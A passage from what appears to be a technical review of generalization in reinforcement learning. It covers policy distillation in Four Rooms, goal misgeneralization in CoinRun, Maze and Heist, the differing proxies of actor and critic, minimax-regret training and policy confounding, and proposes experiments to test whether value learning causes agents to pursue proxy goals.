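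The teachers scored 0.92 on the training layouts and 0.74 on new ones. Ensembles of ten students matched the 0.92 with every dataset, so they differed in how well they generalized. On new layouts, both varied datasets led to significantly better scores than the Teacher dataset, and ensembles of ten did better than single students with all three datasets. A single student trained on the Teacher dataset scored no higher than 0.72. The best ensembles scored at least 0.84, and an ensemble trained on the Explore-Go dataset was significantly better than the original agent.

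The comparison between datasets is fair but not perfectly controlled. The experimenters tuned the training settings separately for each dataset, using 50 of the training layouts for validation. Students trained on the Teacher dataset made about 780,000 updates, while those trained on the Explore-Go dataset made about 49,000, with batches eight times as large. The larger batches may account for some of the difference.

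Collecting the Explore-Go dataset added about 12% to the environment steps used to train the teacher. Each episode starts with an average of 25 exploratory steps, which are not stored, and the teacher then needs about as many to finish. Storing 500,000 states therefore takes roughly a million steps, compared with 8 million for training the teacher. Training ten separate PPO agents would have taken 80 million. The reduction in computing time is smaller, because the teacher took about two hours to train and each student about ten minutes, or 100 minutes for ten students trained one after another. The agent also has to run ten networks instead of one whenever it acts.

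The experiment does not show that varied data would help with an ordinary PPO teacher. Weltevrede and colleagues chose teachers trained with Explore-Go because these have practiced from unusual positions and give good labels there. An agent that has only followed its own best route may give poor labels elsewhere, which the student would copy.

### Why copying actions fails on mixed data

The Mixed dataset worked well for distillation but badly for behavior cloning, where the recorded actions are the labels. If the teacher accounts for a share $w(s)$ of the visits to state $s$, a cloned policy learns

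$$\pi_{clone}(a \mid s) = w(s)\,\pi_T(a \mid s) + \left(1 - w(s)\right)\pi_E(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_E$ the exploring agent. Suppose that in some corner of a room the teacher would move forward with probability 0.9, and the exploring agent turns left with probability 0.8 and moves forward with probability 0.1. If four in five visits to that corner come from the exploring agent, the clone moves forward with probability 0.26 and turns left with probability of about 0.65. In distillation, the label is the teacher's own set of probabilities, no matter which agent reached the corner or what it did there. The student then learns to move forward 90% of the time.

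Ten students cloned from the Mixed data still averaged 0.91 on the training layouts, but at most 0.20 on new ones. This is probably because the teacher's half of the data contains about 50 episodes per training layout, so most of the actions recorded along the teacher's usual routes are the teacher's. A student that recognizes the layout can follow those actions. On a new layout, it has no familiar route and has to rely on a general rule learned partly from an agent that was not looking for the goal.

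Behavior cloning benefited from varied data when all the actions came from the teacher. An ensemble cloned from the Explore-Go dataset generalized significantly better than a single student cloned from the Teacher dataset.

### What averaging cannot remove

Averaging can also do harm if the students disagree strongly, as Nüßlein, Zorn and colleagues (2025) found in *Swarm Behavior Cloning* for ensembles that average the actions of separately cloned policies. If half the policies steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, for example, the average action steers straight into it. Their method trains the policies to agree more closely, which improved returns across eight environments. The risk is greatest for continuous actions such as torques. In Four Rooms, the ensemble averages probabilities and then takes the most probable action, so it never acts on a compromise between turning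 left and turning right.

For level-specific information, the greater limitation is that all the students learn the same shortcuts, because they share the same teacher and levels. Averaging therefore does not remove the shortcuts. To weaken them, an ensemble of distilled students would need to use several teachers or divide the levels among its members, as in Bertran and colleagues' consensus policy.

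The theorem also doesn't cover changes of background, even in games where the background has no effect on the right action and changing it is therefore a symmetry. The proof requires the student to see every training situation with every training background, but a Procgen level always has the same background. Exploring a level can't show the student the same situation with a different background, but it does show more situations with the same one, which makes the background a less reliable guide to any particular action.

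### What this means for the TD explanation

A single student trained on the Teacher dataset did no better on new layouts than the agent it copied, so removing TD gradients was not enough to improve generalization in Four Rooms.

Defenders of the TD explanation have two good replies. First, Four Rooms gives a reward only at the goal, and their theory predicts the most harm in games with frequent rewards. Second, the student learned from narrower data than its teacher, so removing TD gradients could have helped enough to offset the loss of variety and leave the score about the same. A single student trained on the Explore-Go dataset is a better comparison because those data resemble the teacher's training data. That student did outperform the one trained on the Teacher dataset, but the paper claims an improvement over the teacher only for the ensemble.

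The new account does not explain all of the earlier results either. Lyle and colleagues' student networks clearly outperformed their teachers in five Procgen games without an ensemble or exploratory data, so something else must have helped. Both accounts could be right, since a student may benefit from avoiding its teacher's harmful training history and, separately, from better data.

One could compare the two explanations by distilling the same PPO agents into students with and without an extra head that learns the teacher's final values, using both narrow and varied data. If value learning is the main problem, the extra head should lower scores on new levels with either kind of data. If narrow data is the main problem, the choice of dataset should affect those scores much more than the extra head does.

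*Representation Convergence* (2025) also explains the benefit of distillation without value learning. It studies mutual distillation, in which policies learn from one another during training. It reports that this makes them less sensitive to irrelevant image features, and proves that such robustness improves generalization.

### Evidence from other kinds of distillation

Work from 2026 supports the emphasis on data, mostly in settings very different from Procgen. *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026) trained students to play robot air hockey on 20,000 episodes of a teacher's play. Students make mistakes that lead them to states missing from such a dataset, so the researchers also recorded the students' own play and had the teacher label it. This addresses missing states within one task, whereas the additional data in Four Rooms were meant to help on new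 layouts.

*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that training language models on more problems consistently worked better than sampling more answers to each problem. This resembles the arm result, where new rotations helped more than additional students. The study also complicates the assumption of an optimal teacher. The highest-performing of the four teachers it compared was the least effective, because its feedback did not distinguish well between the student's correct and incorrect answers.

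An optimal teacher can also be the wrong choice if it sees the full state and the student sees only part of it, as Song (2025) found in *To Distill or Decide*. But suboptimal or biased demonstrations have made students worse, according to earlier work cited in *SymVD* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation. *Proximal Policy Distillation* (Spigler, 2025) reduces the dependence on the teacher by letting the student collect its own experience and learn from the rewards as well as from the teacher's labels.

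Distillation can also worsen generalization. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) tested it on models that process text, images and video. Students lost accuracy on video tasks outside the training data. The average over text and video tasks fell at every model size, most sharply for the smallest model, which had 0.8 billion parameters. Unlike the students in Four Rooms, which started from random weights, these students were already capable and had abilities to lose. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) therefore measures separately whether a student keeps its existing performance on unfamiliar tasks and whether it improves on it.

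## Goal misgeneralization and the different proxies of actor and critic

An agent that keeps its skills on new levels can still score lower because it applies them to the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles and monsters but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

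This failure is called goal misgeneralization. On new inputs, the agent stays competent but pursues a proxy that coincided with the rewarded goal during training. The test levels here differ systematically from the training levels, whereas in the Procgen studies described earlier both come from the same range of seeds. Langosco and colleagues also used 100,000 training levels, which should be more than enough to close the ordinary generalization gap in CoinRun, so memorizing individual levels is unlikely to explain the behavior.

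### Telling a wrong goal from a loss of skill

To separate the two failures, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$ through a level. In one, the agent was trying to maximize some reward function $R$. In the other, it was following a fixed rule $d$ that links observations to actions, without any goal. The probability of the path under each explanation is an average over the possible reward functions or rules:

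$$p_{agent}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{device}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

Here $\eta$ is how plausible each reward function or rule is beforehand. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if its reward on the new levels is low and $p_{agent}$ is larger than $p_{device}$ on average.

They checked this definition on a 20-by-20 grid with four kinds of path. A lower number in the table means an explanation fits the path better.

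| Path | $-\log p_{agent}$ | $-\log p_{device}$ | Probability of a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, agent reaches it | 5.7 | 20.8 | over 99.9% |
| Goal moved, agent goes to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | over 99.9% |
| Start moved, agent wanders | 72 | 69 | 7% |
| Goal moved, agent reaches it | 10.5 | 30.5 | over 99.9% |

The experimenters constructed these paths by hand, so the test shows only that the definition sorts clear cases correctly. The sums are too large to compute for a game like CoinRun. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that the definition does not specify what counts as low reward.

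Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. They count an agent as capable if a little extra training would let it do the task well. In one of their examples, an agent that has to visit colored spheres in the right order learned to follow a partner that knows the order. When the experimenters turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of competence. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed skillfully and was penalized repeatedly. It scored far worse than an agent acting at random, so a competent agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one.

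### Corners, colors and keys

Langosco and colleagues also produced goal misgeneralization in two versions of Maze and one of Heist. In the first version of Maze, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When they placed it at random, the agent went to the corner anyway. They then trained agents with the cheese anywhere within a region around the corner. Agents trained with larger regions did better on fully random mazes, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

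In the second maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a random position. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to choose between the familiar color and the familiar shape. It went for the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way to the gem. Nothing in training had indicated which feature mattered, so the choice is a mistake only if the designer wanted lines. But it shows how a network's own tendencies determine which goal it learns when the reward fits more than one.

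In the Heist version, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels reversed the ratio. In the test, the agent detoured to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. Unlike the coin's position, key collection did not coincide perfectly with reward even in training. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned it partly because keys provide more frequent feedback than chests do.

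### Random coins in 2% of levels

Langosco and colleagues reduced goal misgeneralization in CoinRun by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. This made agents much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and more randomization helped further.

Two percent of 100,000 levels is 2,000 levels, so the agents had many chances to learn the difference. But the reward at stake was small. An agent that heads right and ignores the coin still runs into it in more than half of the altered levels. If it misses 41% of the coins in 2% of the levels, it loses an average of only 0.08 points out of 10. Ordinary training evidently corrected even this small loss in this game.

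### Replications of the CoinRun result

Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different algorithm, V-MPO, and a network with memory, averaging over ten runs. Their agents trained on about 100 million levels and still learned to head for the end of the level. As a control, the experimenters made the coin invisible, and the agents earned almost exactly the same reward, so they were picking up coins only by accident. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level generalized to coins in any position.

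Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels of *CoinRun* and tested it on 50,000 altered ones, where it got the coin in 59.13% of levels. For comparison, a program that could not seek the coin, and chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down, got it in 55.50%. With so many levels, the difference of 3.63 points is too large to be sampling error, but it need not mean that the trained agent was seeking the coin. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the agent was simply better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the coin was in view behind the agent, but the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

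The invisible coin is a better control than the simple program because it leaves the agent's skills unchanged. The two groups disagree slightly here. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the visible coin less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so the coin may have influenced them somewhat.

Armstrong and colleagues also provide evidence that such agents meet Shah and colleagues' condition. Their proprietary method, ACE, used images from the altered levels to produce two possible reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. After a person chose the coin reward, another 100,000 training steps brought the success rate to 71.70%. Those steps amounted to only 0.05% of the original 200 million, so the agent apparently already had the skills needed to reach the coin.

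### What the critic responds to

None of these results shows whether the critic and the actor learned the same proxy. Langosco and colleagues examined this in CoinRun, using PPO agents with a shared encoder.

They tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The predicted value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also mapped how strongly each pixel affected the prediction. The wall at the end mattered at least as much as the coin, though they caution that these maps do not rule out some effect of the coin.

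In the training levels, an agent that has reached the wall has survived every hazard and is about to earn 10 points, so an accurate critic should predict a high value there. But the critic wrongly predicts a high value at the wall even when the coin isn't there. An agent that has run past the coin and never turns back will earn nothing more, so the correct value is zero. A coin in the agent's path should raise the prediction, because even an agent that ignores coins often runs into them. The critic had learned to predict reward from location, which Langosco and colleagues call a location proxy.

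### The wall that the actor walks through

The actor could have learned either to reach the wall or to keep moving right. In ordinary levels, both lead to the same behavior because the wall stops the agent. To distinguish the two, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. If the actor were pursuing what the critic rated most highly, it should stop at the wall or come back after passing through.

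In all 114 trials in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. In a typical episode, the critic's prediction peaked around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall. The actor then continued into areas that the critic rated lower. The critic had learned to assign high value to the area by the wall, while the actor had simply learned to move right. Langosco and colleagues describe the actor's goal as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy" because the actor did not follow even the critic's flawed proxy.

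A PPO agent does not use its critic to choose actions, which makes the result less surprising. In training, moving right near the end of a level led to the coin, and the episode ended there. The actor never had a chance to learn to stay at the wall, and neither the actor nor the critic had seen the other side. The experiment rules out the idea that the actor heads for wherever the critic predicts the most reward. It is weaker evidence that the two have rival goals, since a critic makes predictions and does not pursue goals.

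The finding shows that an actor and critic can adopt different proxies even when they share an encoder. The shared features must contain some sign of the wall or the end of the level, because the critic responds to it. The policy head received the same features, but its behavior did not depend on them in the same way. Researchers therefore cannot infer an actor's goal from its critic's predictions.

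The experiment does not show where the actor's proxy came from. Langosco and colleagues did not train an agent with separate encoders or block value gradients, so the tendency to move right could have come from policy learning alone. They suggest that an actor could misgeneralize even if its critic had learned the true value function, but they did not test this. Shah and colleagues replicated only the agents' behavior, which confirms that the actor misgeneralizes but not that the critic misgeneralizes in a different way.

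### Training on the levels with the most regret

Random coins worked because they created levels in which the proxy and the rewarded goal call for different behavior. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call these distinguishing levels and study what happens when they are rare. An agent's regret on a level $\theta$ is how far its expected return falls short of the best possible return on that level:

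$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax-regret training instead looks for the policy whose regret is smallest on the mix of levels that is worst for it:

$$\min_\pi \max_\Lambda\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \Lambda}\left[G(\pi;\theta)\right].$$

An adversary chooses the mix $\Lambda$ and changes it as the policy learns. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of mazes and somewhere else in 1%, and finding it earns 1 point. Ignoring discounting, a policy that always goes to the corner and stays there averages 0.99 points, so ordinary training has little left to correct. Its regret is 0 in the common mazes and 1 in the rare ones, so the adversary selects the rare ones more often. If they make up half of training, always going to the corner loses half a point per maze on average instead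 of a hundredth.

Regret works better here than low return. In a maze where walls block every route to the cheese, the return is always zero, but so is the regret, because no policy could do better. An adversary that selected mazes for low return could fill the training set with impossible ones.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two results about this difference. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and training may stop up to $\varepsilon$ short of the optimum. If the share of distinguishing levels is no more than $\varepsilon$, some policy that fully pursues the proxy counts as a successful result of ordinary training. By contrast, every policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax-regret optimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return after deployment. The first result shows that goal misgeneralization is possible, but not that a network will learn it. The second assumes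 that the adversary can choose any level, that the reward is correct there, and that the policy can see the whole level. The guarantee can weaken if part of the level is hidden, as in CoinRun.

The experiments used three small maze games: cheese in a corner, keys and chests, and cheese on a dish. With ordinary training, agents needed about 10% distinguishing levels to generalize correctly in the first two games and about 1% in the third. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

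Two existing methods served as the adversary. One stores and replays high-regret levels, and the other, ACCEL, also makes slightly altered copies of them. In the corner game, both prevented goal misgeneralization when 1% of levels were distinguishing. When ACCEL could calculate regret exactly, it was robust in all three games at every share tested above zero, down to 0.001%. With no distinguishing levels, it succeeded only if its alterations could create them, for example by moving the cheese.

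A designer usually cannot calculate the best possible return on a level, so the experimenters also estimated it from the highest return achieved on that level during training. In the keys and chests environment, this made the estimates of regret unreliable, because chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels and agents seldom reached a high return by chance. With these estimates, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

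The study does not isolate the critic's role. Every method used PPO with a value loss, and the adversary changed the levels for the actor and the critic together. The critic could matter in another way if designers use a value network to estimate regret, as the paper suggests. A critic like the one in CoinRun would predict a high return in any maze with a reachable corner. If the estimate relied on that prediction instead of the return the agent achieved, regret would look low in the mazes the agent needs to practice.

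### Goals left over from earlier training

An agent's proxy can also depend on what it learned before its current task. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (May 2026) trained PPO agents to reach a colored shape in a maze. Some agents had one training stage, and others had a second stage with a new target. Their main analysis covers 108 agents, and another 190 trained with a distracting object in the maze. They tested each agent in 276 kinds of maze with two objects and recorded which object it reached first.

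The agents' choices were mostly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score based on three quarters of the object pairs. The scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties. Training had not required consistent preferences between objects that the agents had never seen together.

Shape generally influenced these choices more than color, which seems to contradict the yellow-gem result. But the balance depended on the object. An agent trained on a red cross mainly sought crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mainly sought red objects. An agent may rely on whichever feature its network picks up most easily, and a thin diagonal line may be harder to recognize than the color yellow.

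Preferences from the first stage often survived the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favored blue objects and diamonds. If the two targets shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature and left the new one weak. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. In a simplified version, each stage changes the target's features equally until their total reaches a fixed level $v^*$:

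$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{v^* - \phi\cdot w}{\|\phi\|^2}\,\phi,$$

where $w$ lists the feature values and $\phi$ marks the features of the target. The table shows the result for $v^* = 1$, starting from zero.

| Feature | After red diamond | After red diamond, then red cross | After red cross only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Diamond | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cross | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

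When the second stage begins, red already provides half the required value, so the cross gains only half as much as it would have alone. The full model also allows for the network learning some features faster than others and confusing similar ones. The full model predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases. A version based only on the last stage was right in 77.3%, so earlier training clearly matters. A version that left out the order of the stages was right in 87.1%, so order has only a small effect overall.

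The persistence of early preferences resembles Igl and colleagues' finding that image classifiers keep old features that are still moderately useful. However, Brown and Young trained each agent only once, and their study does not show whether the old preferences survive in the encoder, the policy head or both.

It does not isolate the critic's role either. In every agent, the actor and critic shared an encoder, and the experimenters measured only which object the agent reached. They did not compare the critic's predictions near the two objects with the agent's choice, so it is unknown whether the critic's preferences persisted as the actor's did.

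## Could memorized value targets cause goal misgeneralization?

The CoinRun critic learned to expect reward at the end wall, and the actor learned to run right whether or not the coin was there. Value learning might have caused the actor's mistake, just as it may lead a policy to depend on the background of a Ninja level. That would take four steps:

1. Learning to predict value strengthens any feature that predicts the return, even one that has nothing to do with the goal.
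2. A shared encoder makes that feature available to the actor.
3. The actor's choices come to depend on it.
4. The dependence persists when the feature and the goal separate.

No published experiment appears to test the whole chain. Langosco and colleagues and Brown and Young used only shared encoders.

Of the four steps, the first has the most support, since critics pick up cues such as the number of remaining steps and the end wall. For the second, Garcin and colleagues found more level information in a shared encoder than in a separate actor encoder, but they did not measure position or elapsed time. The third has the weakest support, since the CoinRun actor ran straight through the wall to which its critic assigned high value. For the fourth, agents clearly keep following proxies on altered levels, but nobody has traced this behavior to a feature that value learning put in the encoder.

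### How value learning could favor a proxy

If the coin is always at the end of the level and the agent always reaches it, the value with $k$ steps to go is $10 \times 0.999^k$. Position predicts this value well, and so does elapsed time if the agent runs at a steady pace. The coin is off screen for much of a long level, so the critic cannot use it there. When the coin comes into view, so does the end wall, which predicts the reward equally well. Value learning therefore puts strong pressure on the encoder to represent progress through the level and little pressure on it to represent the coin.

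Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that provide more frequent feedback. Value targets could provide frequent feedback because they give the encoder a number to fit at every step, even when a game rewards the agent only at the end.

A critic's proxy can also affect the actor through the advantages, with or without a shared encoder. Suppose a few training levels have the coin 30 steps before the wall, and the critic still predicts value from the distance to the wall alone. It predicts a value of 9.70 just before the coin. Taking the coin earns 10 points and ends the episode, so the advantage is only +0.30. If the agent jumps over the coin instead, the critic's prediction keeps rising as the wall gets closer. Even if the agent then waits at the wall for a long time, the estimated advantage of the jump is only about −0.04 at $\lambda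 = 0.95$.

If the agent never turns back, taking the coin is worth 10 points more than missing it, but the critic's proxy shrinks this difference to 0.34 points in the training signal. A learner that used whole returns would get the full difference, though with more noise. The proxy's effect should fade as the critic learns about the altered levels, and the success of random coins in 2% of levels suggests that it does. The effect also requires some altered levels, because the proxy is accurate when the coin is always at the wall.

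### Why memorization is a poor explanation

"Go right" works on every training level, so an agent can learn it without telling levels apart. If value is split into a common part and an offset for each level, the link between position and reward belongs to the common part, which a critic is supposed to learn. The policy also transfers perfectly to new levels with the coin at the end, so the usual generalization gap would not reveal the problem. Methods that stop a network from memorizing levels could make it learn such a proxy more thoroughly.

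Adding levels does not help unless some of them separate the proxy from the goal. Agents trained on 100,000 CoinRun levels still ignored the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues generated a new batch of levels for every round of PPO updates in their ordinary training runs, so the agents had no fixed set to memorize. The agents still pursued the proxy when levels that separated it from the goal were rare. In the game with cheese on a dish, much longer training made them only slightly more robust.

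The actor in CoinRun may not need the critic's features. An agent that always runs right has to detect obstacles, but it doesn't have to track how far it has come. A position feature would be more useful in the maze with cheese in the corner, where the best move depends on the agent's location. The four-step chain is therefore more plausible in that maze than in CoinRun, where researchers found the critic's proxy.

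The reward is also ambiguous for a learner without a critic. If the agent gets 10 points in every training episode for running right and reaching the coin, no method of computing advantages can determine which of the two earned the reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest two conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and a proxy must match the reward in training but diverge from it later. Neither condition involves value prediction, and the theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues about rare distinguishing levels does not involve a critic either.

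### Shortcuts without a critic

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a method for training language models without a learned critic. The model attempts the same problem several times, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a language-model agent on 500 factual questions, where web search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, where running Python code is useful. In one version, every factual question began with a label resembling the name of a web index. The label had no bearing on whether the agent needed to search.

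The experimenters then put the label on school mathematics problems. The agent's search rate was 40.1% with the label and 0.9% without it, a difference of 39.2 percentage points. For an agent trained without labels, the difference was 1.4 points. So reinforcement learning can make an agent's choice depend on an irrelevant cue even if the agent never learns to predict value.

The shortcut formed only for web search, which the agent had learned to use well. Attaching labels that suggested programming to the mathematics problems had little effect on the agent's use of Python, and the agent barely improved at mathematics during training. This fits the condition that an agent needs robust skills before it can misapply them. But an unnecessary search is a much simpler mistake than pursuing the wrong goal through a whole level. Language models also start with associations that a new game-playing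 network lacks. When the experimenters attached the programming labels to the factual questions, unnecessary searches rose by at most 3.5 points.

Brown and Young's model of agents' preferences is weaker evidence of the same kind, because it predicts most of the agents' choices without simulating value learning. But the agents had critics, and these may have influenced which features the model had to treat as easy to learn.

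### Habits that the agent's own behavior creates

*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes another source of shortcuts, called policy confounding. An agent that always behaves the same way can make two otherwise unrelated things coincide. It can then use one as a sign of the other, which works until something forces the agent off its usual path.

The main example is a small maze with a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. A signal at the start indicates which goal is correct. The agent gains 1 point for reaching that goal and loses 1 point for reaching the other. It sees the signal only once but can remember it. A trained agent takes the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. Once it does so every time, it can forget the signal, because its location reveals which goal is correct.

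The table compares an agent that goes by its location with one that remembers the signal, ignoring the small penalty for each step.

| Situation | Location matches signal | Average reward using location | Average reward using memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent picks its path at random | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| Agent usually picks the matching path | 90% | 0.8 | 1 |
| Agent always picks the matching path | 100% | 1 | 1 |
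| Ice moves the agent to the other path | 0% | −1 | 1 |

The benefit of remembering the signal shrinks from 1 point to nothing as the policy becomes more consistent, even though the maze stays the same. In the test maze, patches of ice push the agent onto the other path, where its habit leads it to the wrong goal.

PPO agents developed this habit in the icy maze, where their scores rose at first and then fell as they settled on fixed paths. Suau and colleagues confirmed the cause by changing only the signal in the agents' stored observations. The policies did not respond to the change in places where it should have mattered. Replacing 20% of the agents' actions with random ones during training prevented the decline in this maze, but random actions were not enough in another of the study's environments.

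A Q-learning agent with a store of 100,000 past steps kept performing well on the icy maze. Its performance declined with a store of only 10,000 steps, which soon contained almost only its latest behavior. Q-learning chooses actions using bootstrapped value predictions, so value learning and bootstrapping cannot be enough to cause this kind of shortcut. The narrower experience in the smaller store better explains the difference.

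Suau and colleagues also apply the idea of policy confounding to the timer in the Sonic levels. The timer can indicate the agent's location only if the agent always follows the same route at the same speed. They distinguish this from the CoinRun experiment, where the designers placed the coin at the right-hand end regardless of what the agent did. Policy confounding may still explain why elapsed time becomes a useful cue in CoinRun, but it does not explain why the coin is at the right-hand end.

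These shortcuts therefore have different sources and call for different remedies.

| Shortcut | Example | Why it works in training | Effect of more levels of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-specific cue | A black background means a short Ninja level | The training set is small | Weakens it |
| Proxy valid on all training levels | The coin is at the right-hand end | The designer always puts it there | Leaves it intact |
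| Habit | The upper path means a green signal | The agent behaves consistently | Little, unless they vary its route |

A critic can even help an agent avoid habits. In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) analyzes a corridor where the agent has to collect a key before opening a door. An agent that picks the better action half the time has an 83.2% probability of having the key when it reaches the door. Moving right at the door is worth 1 with the key and 0 without it. If training multiplies each update by these raw values, trying the door without the key produces an update of zero, so the agent learns nothing from it.

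A critic that knows only the agent's location predicts the average value there, 0.695. Subtracting this prediction gives an advantage of +0.305 with the key and −0.695 without it, so training now discourages moving right without the key. Subtracting this baseline does not change the exact policy gradient, but it matters when a batch contains few of the rare cases. In three small grid worlds, agents trained on advantages handled unfamiliar situations well, while those trained on raw action values did poorly. Rescaling the advantages within each batch, as most PPO implementations do, removed the benefit in the corridor.

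This protection requires training data that includes some cases where the shortcut fails, and advantages that reflect what actually happened in those cases. The CoinRun agent may not meet either condition. Suau notes that the analysis no longer holds if the action values come entirely from a learned function that doesn't depend on the relevant variable. The agent that jumps over the coin is close to that case, because most of its advantage estimate comes from a critic whose output doesn't depend on the coin.

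### What distillation would do in CoinRun

Copying the CoinRun policy into a fresh student network would remove the value gradients, but the student could still learn a goal the designer didn't intend. If the coin is at the right-hand end of the level in every stored observation, "go right" and "go to the coin" predict the same actions, so a student that learned either rule could match the teacher perfectly.

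The student might still end up with a different rule from its teacher's. It starts from scratch and doesn't have to predict values, so the end wall and elapsed time may be less prominent in its features. But it has to go right whenever the coin is off screen, and the same rule works once the coin appears, so it gains nothing by also learning to seek the coin. The teacher's exact probabilities might contain a hint, for example if it jumps slightly more often when the coin is higher up, but a teacher that ignores coins would give no such hint.

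More varied data would make matters worse if the labels came from the same teacher. Suppose the experimenter moves the coins and records the teacher running past one. With the coin behind it, the teacher still goes right with probability 0.95 and left with probability 0.05. A student that turned back for the coin with probability 0.95 would have a KL loss of 2.65, while one that ignored the coin could reach zero. The new observations distinguish the two goals, but the loss is lower for the wrong one. The varied data in the Four Rooms experiment helped because the teacher's actions were mostly good in the additional states.

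Training on rewards from levels with moved coins could correct the mistake in either the student or the teacher, so distillation is more useful here as a diagnostic. An experimenter could train many students on the original levels, half with a shared-encoder agent's actor as the teacher and half with a separate-encoder agent's actor. If students often sought moved coins when their teachers did not, something in the teachers' training beyond the ambiguous labels must have favored the proxy. If this happened only with shared-encoder teachers, value gradients would be a likely cause.

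### An experiment on the whole chain

A critic can affect the actor by training the actor's encoder and by supplying its advantages. A direct test has to separate these two effects, and four agents would cover the combinations.

| | Advantages from a separate critic | Advantages from group returns |
|---|---|---|
| **Value gradients reach the actor's encoder** | Actor has an extra value head | Actor has the same extra value head |
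| **No value gradients reach it** | Ordinary separate networks | No value prediction at all |

The extra head would be used only to train the encoder, not to compute advantages. One variant in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* used a similar division. A fifth agent should use ordinary PPO with a shared encoder, for comparison with the published CoinRun results.

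An agent could compute advantages from group returns by playing each level eight times and subtracting the group's average return from each attempt's return. Ignoring discounting, if six attempts earn 10 points and two earn nothing, the average is 7.5, so each success has an advantage of +2.5 and each failure −7.5. The average is specific to the level, but no network has to represent it. *Group Policy Gradient* (2025) extends this approach from language models to general decision problems and proves that its gradient estimate converges as the groups get larger. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) studies GRPO in classical reinforcement-learning environments.

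Each agent should train on either 200 or 100,000 levels. In one condition, the coin would always be at the end. In another, it would be somewhere else in 1% of levels, which is enough to show whether value learning slows the correction of a proxy. With 200 levels, an agent could memorize the two altered levels individually, so the test should use both new levels and familiar layouts with moved coins.

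Coin-seeking needs its own measure, because an agent can collect coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues' invisible-coin baseline suggests one:

$$\text{coin-seeking} = P(\text{reaches coin} \mid \text{visible}) - P(\text{reaches coin} \mid \text{invisible}).$$

An agent that reaches 60% of visible coins and 57% of invisible ones in the same places scores only 3 percentage points. The coins should be off the direct route, so that an agent that ignores them rarely reaches one. The experimenters could measure competence separately by recording how often the agent dies or gets stuck on new levels with the coin at the end. They should compare agents at equal competence, since an agent without a critic may learn more slowly.

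They would also need to check the steps in between. They could measure how well each actor's features predict position, elapsed time and whether a coin is present. To find out whether the actor uses these features, they could alter one part of the image, such as the end wall, and record how the action probabilities change.

| Result at equal competence | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Value gradients reduce coin-seeking with either kind of advantage | Value learning promotes the proxy through the encoder |
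| Advantages from a critic reduce coin-seeking, but value gradients do not | The critic misdirects the actor's updates or data collection, and separate encoders would not help |
| All agents ignore the coin when it is always at the end, and correct equally fast when it sometimes moves | The ambiguous reward is enough to explain the failure |
| Value gradients reduce coin-seeking with 200 levels but not with 100,000 | Memorizing levels contributes, but cannot explain the published failures |
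| Agents with a critic seek coins more | The critic protects against the proxy |

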